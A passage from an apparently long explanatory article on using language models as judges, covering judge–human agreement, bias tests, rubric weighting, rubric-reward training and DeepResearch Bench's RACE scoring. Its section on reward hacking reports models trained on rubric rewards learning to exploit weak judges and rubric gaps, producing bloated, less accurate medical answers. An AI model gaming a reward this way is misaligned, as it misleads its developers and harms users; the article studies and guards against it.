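*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also reports a fair comparison, using yes/no labels for whether a response committed a particular violation listed in a rubric. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between the judge and people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's agreement with combined labels from five experts fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. That comparison favours the judge, but the judge also agreed well with each expert separately, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88.

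Some favourable results rest on less evidence. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judge–human agreement is within about 0.02 of agreement between humans, but this is based on two students and 20 tasks. RAND, an American research institute, reports that its best rubric-based grader did as well as people or better, but the people were a small pilot group of non-experts. *Beyond One Path* (2026) cites a range for human agreement from an earlier study instead of measuring it on the same items. Its judge agreed with people least on originality.

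Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that people agree too little about emotional support to serve as a standard, so trust in an evaluation should rest on other grounds. Their evidence is that judges from different companies agree, findings hold when the judge changes, and the scores reproduce the known order of older and newer models. Alpha across five judges was 0.91, while they put the ceiling for correlation between people at about 0.45.

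However, these checks compare the judges with other models, not with the people who needed support. Huang and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with participants' own ratings of 64 real conversations and found a correlation of only about 0.40, or 0.15 using a correlation measure that handles tied scores better. They call the gap unresolved. High agreement between judges can't resolve it, because the judges may all reward the same quality even if people don't care about it.

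The evidence therefore supports using judges for narrow yes/no questions, but only weakly for graded impressions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with the majority of three experts 78 to 84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed the requirements, but only 50 to 66% of the time on clear execution, a more subjective criterion. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a judge on human-written stories. Its rank correlation with people was 0.23 for creativity and above 0.30 on only one of eleven subjective qualities, elaboration, which depends partly on length. A low correlation doesn't prove that the judge is at fault, since people may agree with each other just as little about creativity.

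### Consistency and validity

A judge can agree with itself and with other judges and still measure the wrong thing, like the raters in the earlier example who took off a point for every long word. Consistency is still necessary, because a judge whose scores change at random can't measure anything well. That is why GPT-4's low agreement with itself on readability in FLASK was a bad sign.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that studies often leave out how well a judge agrees with itself, and that existing benchmarks have no such figures for human raters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates a judge's consistency from its agreement with people, because problems with each need different remedies. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistaken standard. In Huang and colleagues' data, scores varied about fifteen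 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so running one judge twice would have missed most of the uncertainty.

### Four tests for bias

A developer can find many faults without new human ratings by changing something that shouldn't matter and scoring the response again. They should first score some unchanged responses twice, to learn how much the scores vary by chance.

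| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap the two responses. For pointwise scores, change the order of the aspects in the prompt. | Verdicts change, mostly in favour of one position |
| Padding | Make a response longer without adding content | The score for insightfulness or readability rises |
| Wording | Reword the rubric or change the scale, but keep the meaning | Scores change more than between repeated runs, or models change places |
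| Aspects | Correlate each pair of aspects, in the judge's scores and in people's | The judge's correlations are much higher than people's |

**Order.** In 2023, GPT-4 tended to favour the first of two responses and ChatGPT the second. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) counted a verdict as a draw if it changed when the responses were swapped, as did *VibeCheck*. This removes the bias from the result but hides how large it was, so a developer should count the changed verdicts before treating them as draws. If nearly all of them favour one position, the judge is reacting to the order, but if they are split about evenly, it probably can't reliably tell which response is better.

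**Padding.** Saito and colleagues had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. This doesn't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better and people tend to prefer longer answers too, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. GPT-3.5 was more biased than GPT-4.

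Padding a response keeps its content fixed, so the cause of any change in score is clearer. Zheng and colleagues tested this earlier by repeating items in a list, which fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10%. In FLASK, Ye and colleagues also padded answers and counted how often GPT-4's scores stayed the same. That measure treats every change as a fault, but a padded response may be less readable, so the direction of the change is more informative. Padding adds no ideas, so the insightfulness score should stay the same, and the readability score should stay the same or fall.

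In a similar test, another model rewrites a response in its own style and a person checks that the content hasn't changed. Ye and colleagues noticed that on some skills GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's style to Bard's, while people did not. Judges may also favour models from their own company. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark whether answers by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were correct. When one of the judges, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, made a mistake, it almost always accepted a wrong answer instead of rejecting a right one. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for this kind of favouritism and found none. Since the findings differ, it's worth testing each judge.

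**Wording.** The PReMISE audit includes a test with reworded rubrics, and a similar test should vary the rating scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff used a scale from −3 to 3, judges' toxicity ratings were 0.31 points too high on average when converted to a scale from 1 to 7, probably because zero suggests a neutral sentence rather than a moderately toxic one. Small changes to the prompt or scale can also change which judge seems best. GLM-5.3 matched people best on toxicity with four combinations of prompt and scale but ranked ninth of ten with two others. In *Observational Equivalence*, changing the prompt affected most models' labels more on texts that people disagreed about, so a test on clear cases alone would miss much of this effect.

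The judge's scores for two aspects may reasonably correlate highly if people's scores do too. The judge has failed if its scores for insightfulness and readability correlate at 0.8 while one person's scores typically correlate at 0.4. The developer should compare the judge with individual raters here, because averaging people's scores can raise the correlations between aspects.

Even highly correlated aspects can be worth keeping. In Huang and colleagues' original rubric, a single underlying factor explained 71% of the variation in nine aspects, and two of them had a correlation of 0.90. But between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for holding back advice when a user only wanted to be heard fell 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine fell only 0.32.

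## Combining the scores and using them

A feedback model returns one score for each aspect of a response. Separate scores are better for finding faults in the model that wrote the response, but some uses need a single number. For example, a developer choosing which of two models to release needs one overall score for each, and the usual training algorithms need one reward per response.

### Why every total contains a value judgement

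Suppose the bread answer gets a 4 for insightfulness and a 3 for readability, and a plainer answer gets a 3 and a 5. With equal weights, the plainer answer wins by 8 to 7. If insightfulness counts three times as much as readability, the bread answer wins by 15 to 14. No measurement can show which weights are right, because any weights, including equal ones, express a judgment about how much readability a reader should give up for more insight.

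Adding scores also assumes that strength in one aspect makes up for weakness in another. A developer who thinks a false answer is worthless, however clear, should set a minimum score for accuracy instead.

Cao and colleagues use a formula that makes the weights explicit. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = σ(b + w·d)

Here *d* lists the comparisons on each aspect, with +1 if A has more of it and −1 if B does. *w* lists the weights, and w·d is the sum of the comparisons, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* allows for a general leaning towards A or B, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability.

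Suppose two judges agree that A is more insightful (+1) and B is more specific (−1), and *b* is zero for both.

| | Weight of insightfulness | Weight of specificity | w·d | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Second judge | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

The judges agree on the responses' qualities but prefer different responses. If A were both more insightful and more specific, the probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.79, and the difference in weights would hardly matter.

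### Learning the weights from examples

A developer can choose the weights directly or fit them to pairs of responses with known winners. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each of their 17 datasets, whose reference labels came from people, AI models or benchmarks. They used three quarters of the pairs and kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes fixed. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 5.5 percentage points, but only 4.0 without RM-Bench, where style differences between responses made the labels easy to predict.

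They also compared reweighting with two other ways of adapting four of the judges. Fine-tuning trains the judge itself on the labels. Rubric prompting adds the six attributes with the largest fitted weights to the judge's prompt and lets the judge balance them. The table gives the percentage agreement with the reference labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
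| No adaptation | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric prompting, six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting, the same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

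With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges. A label shows which response won but not why, so a few hundred labels provide little information for fine-tuning, while reweighting has to learn only 87 numbers. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges.

Reweighting also did better than rubric prompting on three judges and roughly matched it on the fourth. On the smallest Qwen model, rubric prompting raised agreement but moved the judge's own weights further from those that best fit the labels. So naming insightfulness and readability in a prompt doesn't control how much weight the judge gives each.

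The main drawback of reweighting is the number of judge calls it needs. Comparing two responses on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls. Using only six attributes reduces this to 12 and lowers agreement by less than 1.5 points, but Cao and colleagues needed all 87 to find the best six.

The formula is also too simple for some judgements. Each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed amount, regardless of the prompt or the other attributes. The formula can't express that an insight adds no value if it is false, or that extra detail helps only up to a point. ArmoRM's weights, which depend on the prompt, solve part of this problem. Cao and colleagues suggest that such limits may explain why fine-tuning did better with more labels.

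Fitted weights also reproduce the standard used to label the data. Wordier responses tended to win in Nectar, which has labels from an AI, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, which has labels from benchmarks. A judge fitted to one of these datasets would learn a preference about length that the other contradicts.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A combined score can also hide disagreement between readers. Suppose three home bakers give the bread answer 5, 5 and 4 for insightfulness, and three food chemists give it 2, 2 and 3. The average is 3.5, which is lower than every baker's score and higher than every chemist's.

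The simplest remedy is to publish the distribution of ratings. This takes almost no work if the developer has kept the individual scores, and it shows that the raters fall into two clusters. With only six ratings, however, those clusters can arise by chance, and the spread reflects careless rating as well as differences in taste. Running a model judge several times is a poor substitute for adding raters, because its repeated scores can agree far more closely than different people's scores do, as GPT-4's did on insightfulness in FLASK.

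Separate weights for each group of users are more useful when a developer has to act on the scores. If one group has the first judge's weights from the example above and another has the second's, the developer can report a winner for each group or show each group the response it is likely to prefer. When both groups prefer the same response, nobody has to decide whose weights matter more. But someone has to define the groups, members of the same group may disagree, and each group needs its own labels. Cao and colleagues tested reweighting on three datasets and found that it gained little from more than 128 to 256 labels per dataset. Separate weights also account only for differences in priorities. The bakers and chemists disagree about how insightful the answer is, so they need separate insightfulness scores as well.

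A developer can also give no verdict when the judges are too divided. This avoids ranking models on near-even splits, but the result depends on the cut-off and the choice of judges. To select pairs for closer study, Cao and colleagues counted a pair as contested if at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the less popular response. By that rule, 23% of all pairs were contested, ranging from 7.7% in one dataset to 43.1% in another. Leaving out the two smallest judges removed 2,302 of the 11,524 contested pairs. Withholding verdicts, like dropping divisive prompts from a benchmark, leaves some of a model's behaviour unmeasured, so the developer should report how many items had no verdict and what they were about.

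The distribution is the best default for a published evaluation. If the developer also records which group each rater belongs to, readers can calculate group averages or apply their own cut-off.

### Scores as a training target

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the higher-scoring ones. Two projects from 2026 applied this to open-ended writing.

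*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-32B to write a rubric for each of about 19,000 writing requests. Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 dimensions, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes the score levels for each. The model being trained receives the rubric along with the request. Qwen3-32B then scores the response, and the reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum.

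This formula has no explicit weights, but each dimension's maximum score acts as its weight. The instructions let Qwen3-32B write between five and eight levels for each dimension, with two points per level, so the maximum can be from 10 to 16. A dimension with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, even if it has more levels only because they were easier to describe.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, trained models to criticise and revise a draft while thinking, before giving the final answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses a rubric to compare the answer with a strong reference answer, and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also gives each piece of self-criticism +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a fix that suits the rubric and leads to that fix in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. If the answer at least ties, the reward is

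0.25 × answer score + 0.75 × average score for self-criticism

An answer that loses gets 0. The second term shortened the model's thinking by about 20% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and writing scores rose slightly. But with these weights, an answer that beats the reference after only faulty self-criticism gets 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, which is less than a losing answer gets.

Both projects report large gains. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B before and after training.

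| Training method | Test | Scored by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer-R1 | WritingBench | The benchmark's own judge model | 71.3 | 87.1 |
| Writer-R1 | WritingBench | Four human experts | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| Writer-R1 | HelloBench | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 68.2 | 73.3 |
| R2-Write | WritingBench | The benchmark's own judge model | 71.8 | 83.8 |
| R2-Write | HelloBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.8 | 82.0 |
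| R2-Write | DeepResearch Bench, insight | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3 | 44.0 |
| R2-Write | DeepResearch Bench, readability | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.2 | 49.5 |

The human ratings are the best evidence. The experts didn't know which model had written each text, and the gain they found (14.9 points) was close to the judge model's (15.8). A smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Writer-R1 gained 16.2 points in the experts' ratings and 18.2 in the judge model's. However, the experts used the benchmark's criteria and scoring rules, so their ratings don't show which texts they would have chosen to read.

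Liu and colleagues had three human experts review the scores and reasons that three judge models gave on 100 cases. The experts agreed with the judges 90.3% of the time. This probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because it is easier to accept a plausible score than to arrive at the same one independently. The responses also came from a model other than the trained one, so the agreement is not evidence that people prefer the trained model's writing.

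Only about a quarter of each gain came from reinforcement learning. The rest came from an earlier stage of supervised training, in which the model imitates selected examples. For the smaller Writer-R1, supervised training raised the WritingBench score from 68.1 to 81.6, and reinforcement learning raised it to 86.3. For R2-Write, the score rose from 71.8 to 80.7 and then to 83.8.

The form of the reward also affected the model's score. Without the supervised stage, Liu and colleagues' model scored 78.4 when the reward came from a judge comparing its answers with a reference, and 73.4 when the judge rated each answer on its own.

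### Raising the score without raising the quality

A model in training learns whatever raises its reward, including ways to exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems on medical and scientific questions. They trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three frontier models to check the judge's verdicts.

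On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's newly credited checklist items early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

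Training with a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded a response for including something. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading.

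*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the item scores. In a sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to write. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists, its score on question-specific checklists like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, about whether the response suited the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

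The researchers then changed how the items produced a reward:

| Reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate items | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate items, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Items in groups, with credit only if the whole group passes | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole checklist | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 |

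Shorter answers barely helped, while every change to how the scores were added up helped somewhat. None came close to restoring the original score, so the sum accounts for only part of the damage. Letting the judge combine the items into one overall score hides the value judgement behind the weights, but here it was harder to exploit than an explicit sum. Gunjal and colleagues' best version of rubric training, described earlier, also used an overall score.

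Writing, however, improved after training on a sum of separate items. Its appropriateness score rose by 16 points, and two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred it to the untrained model's writing. This fits the experts' ratings of Writer-R1, but the researchers could not explain why writing improved when medical answers got worse. The evidence of harm in both of these studies also comes from model judges, which may share blind spots.

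One aspect of a response can also get worse while its total score improves. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that this happened, and that training favoured the dimensions with the most rubric coverage. A rubric with nine items about content and one about readability could therefore teach a model to write thorough but hard-to-read answers. The paper's remedy is to compare responses within each dimension before combining the results.

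Insightfulness scores are easy to exploit too. Suppose a model is rewarded for giving causes that also explain things the user didn't ask about. It could learn to end every answer about food with a list of other foods that harden in the fridge, and readers would soon stop finding the list insightful.

Developers can watch for such habits during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring the model's responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its responses to match. But if both judges use the same rubric, both can miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. Developers should also show people pairs of responses from before and after training, without the rubric, and ask which is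 more insightful, which is easier to read and which they would rather have received.

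## A complete case: research reports scored on insight and readability

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, often for several minutes, and then writes a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on 100 tasks written by experts, half in Chinese and half in English. Its method of scoring the reports, RACE, combines criteria written for each task, explicit weights and a reference report.

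### From a task to a score

RACE has four dimensions. Insight covers the depth, originality, logic and value of the analysis. Readability covers structure, fluency, presentation of data and ease of understanding. The other two are comprehensiveness and instruction following. A judge, originally Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores a report in four steps:

1. The judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among the dimensions. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results.
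2. It writes weighted criteria for each dimension. If the task is about how remote work affects commercial property, one criterion might be whether the report covers differences between cities.
3. It reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. RACE removes the citations first, because long ones can distort the scores.
4. RACE adds up the weighted scores for each report and calculates

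final score = report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

The weights below come from an example in the judge's instructions, a task about whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. The scores are invented.

| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
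| Readability | 0.15 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.15 | 8.00 |

The final score is 7.15 / 15.15, or 0.472, which the leaderboard would show as 47.2. One more point for insight would raise it to 0.484, and one more for readability would raise it to 0.477. The judge, without input from the person who requested the report, weighted insight more than twice as heavily as readability here.

A score of 50 means that a report is as good as the reference. The formula squeezes scores together, so a perfect report gets only 55.6 when the reference total is 8 out of 10. In the original test, Google's agent scored 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and xAI's 40.2. If the references averaged 8, those scores correspond to about 7.7, 7.1, 5.9 and 5.4 on the judge's own scale. The gap of 1.9 between the top two is about half a point on that scale.

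Comparing the report with a reference also reduces the effect of a strict judge. If a judge halved both totals in the example, the final score would stay the same. If it took two points off each, the score would fall only from 47.2 to 46.2.

The four agents differed more on insight (35.4 to 48.5) than on readability (44.1 to 49.4). *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which reuses RACE to test reward models, has a similar example. On a task about how the wealthiest governments invest, one report had its largest lead over another on insight (7.1 points).

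Scores also depend on the choice of reference reports. Du and colleagues used reports that Google's agent wrote in April 2025, so that agent was scored against its own work and could be expected to get about 50. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still used the same references in September 2026. They may no longer set a high standard, and a judge that takes them as a model could undervalue a good report that is organised differently.

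None of the four dimensions measures factual accuracy. A separate method, FACT, looks up each cited page and checks whether it supports the claim. Google's agent came first on RACE, but its citations supported its claims only 81% of the time, compared with 90% for Perplexity's. RACE's judge isn't given the citations, so it may reward an unsupported claim as an insight.

### How closely RACE matches experts

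Du and colleagues tested RACE on 50 of the Chinese tasks. Each of the four agents wrote one report per task, and three experts scored all four reports on each dimension and overall, using only basic criteria. This took 225 hours. Four reports make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs across the 50 tasks. The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts about which report in a pair was better.

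| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One overall score, without criteria | 58.89% |
| Full RACE | 71.33% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11% |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.56% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.56% |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% |

The weights made almost no difference, perhaps because a report that is better on one dimension is usually better on the others. The weights matter mainly in close cases like the worked example. The reference report made the most difference, since judges in early trials without one gave nearly every report a high score.

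RACE agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another, but the gap of 2.9 points is small for 300 pairs. It is also unclear whether the comparison is fair. Du and colleagues say they took the human preference from the three experts' average scores, which would give RACE an easier test than the experts had. But the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 300. For example, 58.89% of 300 is 176.7, while 58.89% of 900 is 530. The researchers may have compared RACE with each expert separately, which would be fair, or averaged three runs of the judge.

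They also report a correlation of 0.995 between the agents' average scores from RACE and from the experts, but there were only four agents, and the judge without any criteria reached 0.989. Within single tasks, the correlation averaged 0.60, even after they left out 13 tasks on which the experts' scores were too inconsistent. RACE is therefore much better at ranking agents than at ranking individual reports. All these figures are for overall quality, so they don't show whether RACE's insight score matches experts' judgments of insight.

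People agree with RACE far more when they see its scores first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria and called 97.5% of them reasonable. Like the expert review of the judges in *R2-Write*, this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings.

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had GPT-4o score each report alone, without a reference, from 0 to 4 on qualities including insightfulness and clarity. They adjusted the prompts until the scores came close to the average of three experts on 120 reports. Even on those reports, GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.72 points. The four agents they compared differed by only 0.42 points on insightfulness, so a single score is weak evidence of which agent is better, though averaging over 100 reports helps.

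### Other judges and other long texts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven judge models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes the 200 reports from Du and colleagues' human study and five other sets of long texts. Accuracy is how often a judge prefers the same text as the human raters. The table shows average accuracy on four of the six sets, with the model tested both ways counted as two judges.

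| Texts | GPT-5.2, no rubric | GPT-5.2, rubric | Average, no rubric | Average, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Research reports rated on structure, presentation and bias | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Creative writing | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Clinical reviews, rated on insight | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Chen, Dong and colleagues give 0.5 as the accuracy of random guessing, but a judge can score lower without preferring worse texts. If it gives two reports the same score, that counts as correct only if the human scores were also tied. Refusals and inputs too long for the model count as errors. Ties probably explain GPT-5.2's accuracy of 0.47 on the DeepResearch Bench reports, because its scores had a positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.26). A rubric with several weighted criteria makes ties less likely, which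 may account for part of the rise to 0.71. The judge's ranking of the reports also improved, with the correlation rising to 0.46.

With a rubric, all eight versions scored between 0.69 and 0.72 on these reports. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached 0.69, so the choice of judge mattered much less than having a rubric.

On creative writing, the rubric slightly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, made no difference to one other judge and slightly lowered the accuracy of the remaining six. The dataset kept only pairs of texts that professional evaluators had scored at least one point apart on a scale from 0 to 3, so the pairs were not especially close.

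The clinical reviews are the most direct test of insight. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared 90 pairs of reviews for depth of analysis and key findings. Across all the judges, with and without rubrics and references, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. With only 90 pairs, random guessing would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, so there is little sign that any of the judges could recognise insight in these reviews. The rubric lowered accuracy for all eight judge versions. Without a rubric, they reversed their preference in 21% to 56% of pairs when the order of the two reviews changed.

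One case from another set of reports suggests why insight is hard to judge. A chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly software commands and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max, used as the judge, gave the response 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The higher score seems to reflect the amount of relevant material, although the report barely answered the question.

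### Learning the criteria from experts' choices

RACE's judge writes criteria from the task alone, with no information about what experts value. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, matched human ratings best when it gave judges expert guidance on each task. Merely dividing the overall score into dimensions lowered agreement among five judge models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.46 to 0.32.

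Expert guidance for every task is expensive. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to write criteria that predict experts' choices. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. They had to choose one report even if the two seemed equal. When their considerations conflicted, they were told to prioritize relevance to the request, then usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order. Insight was not on the list, and coherence, the criterion closest to readability, came last.

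Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.428. Kappa was highest on law (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily readers can verify the content. The difference looks smaller in raw agreement, which was about 75% for law and 67% for the arts.

The researchers also made the task hard on purpose. They generated several reports for each request and kept only the best two, because a model learns little about fine distinctions from an obviously bad report. Experts would probably agree more often on a random pair.

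Their rubric generator reads a request and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A judge scores both reports against these criteria. The generator gets a reward of +1 if the experts' choice scores higher and −1 if not, and a second reward if another model rates the rubric clear and complete. The table shows how often each method picked the same report as the experts in about 570 new pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
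|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 58.5% |
| The same model, rewarded only for rubrics that another model rates highly | 61.5% |
| The same model, rewarded only for matching experts' choices | 64.8% |
| The same model, with both rewards | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than guessing, and GPT-5's rubrics did barely better than its direct choices. Most of the gain from training came from the experts' choices. Adding the second reward improved the result by only five pairs.

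Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a research agent. Its overall score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. Its insight score rose by 9.6 points and its readability score by 6.3. A Gemini judge assigned these RACE scores, so they don't measure how much better a person would find the reports.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

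Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement between experts a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their choices. They conclude that most of the generator's remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But the generator doesn't have to match a single expert. Its target is the majority choice of at least three, and the best possible model would always pick the report that most experts prefer. How often that model would be right depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Two extreme cases show the range, assuming three independent votes per pair:

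- **Some pairs are clear and the rest are even.** Experts always agree on 42.8% of pairs and split evenly on the others. Two experts then agree on 0.428 + 0.572 / 2, or 71.4%, of all pairs. The best model gets every clear pair right and half of the others, so it also scores 71.4%.
- **Every pair has the same split.** About 83% of experts prefer one report and 17% the other. Two experts again agree 71.4% of the time (0.827² + 0.173²). But the majority of three experts picks the more popular report 92% of the time, so the best model scores 92%.

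Real pairs will fall between these cases, so the ceiling is at least 71.4%. By the same reasoning, another expert would match the majority on 71% to 78% of pairs. The generator's 65.7% is below that range.

Ambiguity also can't explain all the generator's errors. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If the rate was similar for the test pairs and the generator guessed whenever the experts were split, it must have got about 23% of the unanimous pairs wrong, and those mistakes would make up more than a third of its errors.

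Some judges have already agreed with people more often than people agree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with relevant degrees compared reports by automated research systems. The judge agreed with a single person 68% of the time, while two people agreed 58% of the time. That study used only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%. In LongJudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini reached 74.7% agreement with experts on the DeepResearch Bench reports when it had both a rubric and a reference, compared with 68.4% between experts. But it was compared with the experts' average, and another expert might match that average about as well.

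Newer models have not moved far beyond this level. In May 2026, with Google about to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro, *DeepResearch Bench* tested three possible replacements on the same human ratings and chose GPT-5.5. The three models' agreement with the experts was 70% to 72%, about the same as the original judge's a year earlier and 1.3 to 3 points above the agreement between experts, now put at 68.78%. The judges may be close to the highest agreement possible for these reports, or they may all miss the same things that experts value. Asking ten or more experts about each of a few hundred pairs would help to show which. Better judges could gain little if the experts were almost evenly split on most pairs, but much more if most pairs had a clear favourite.
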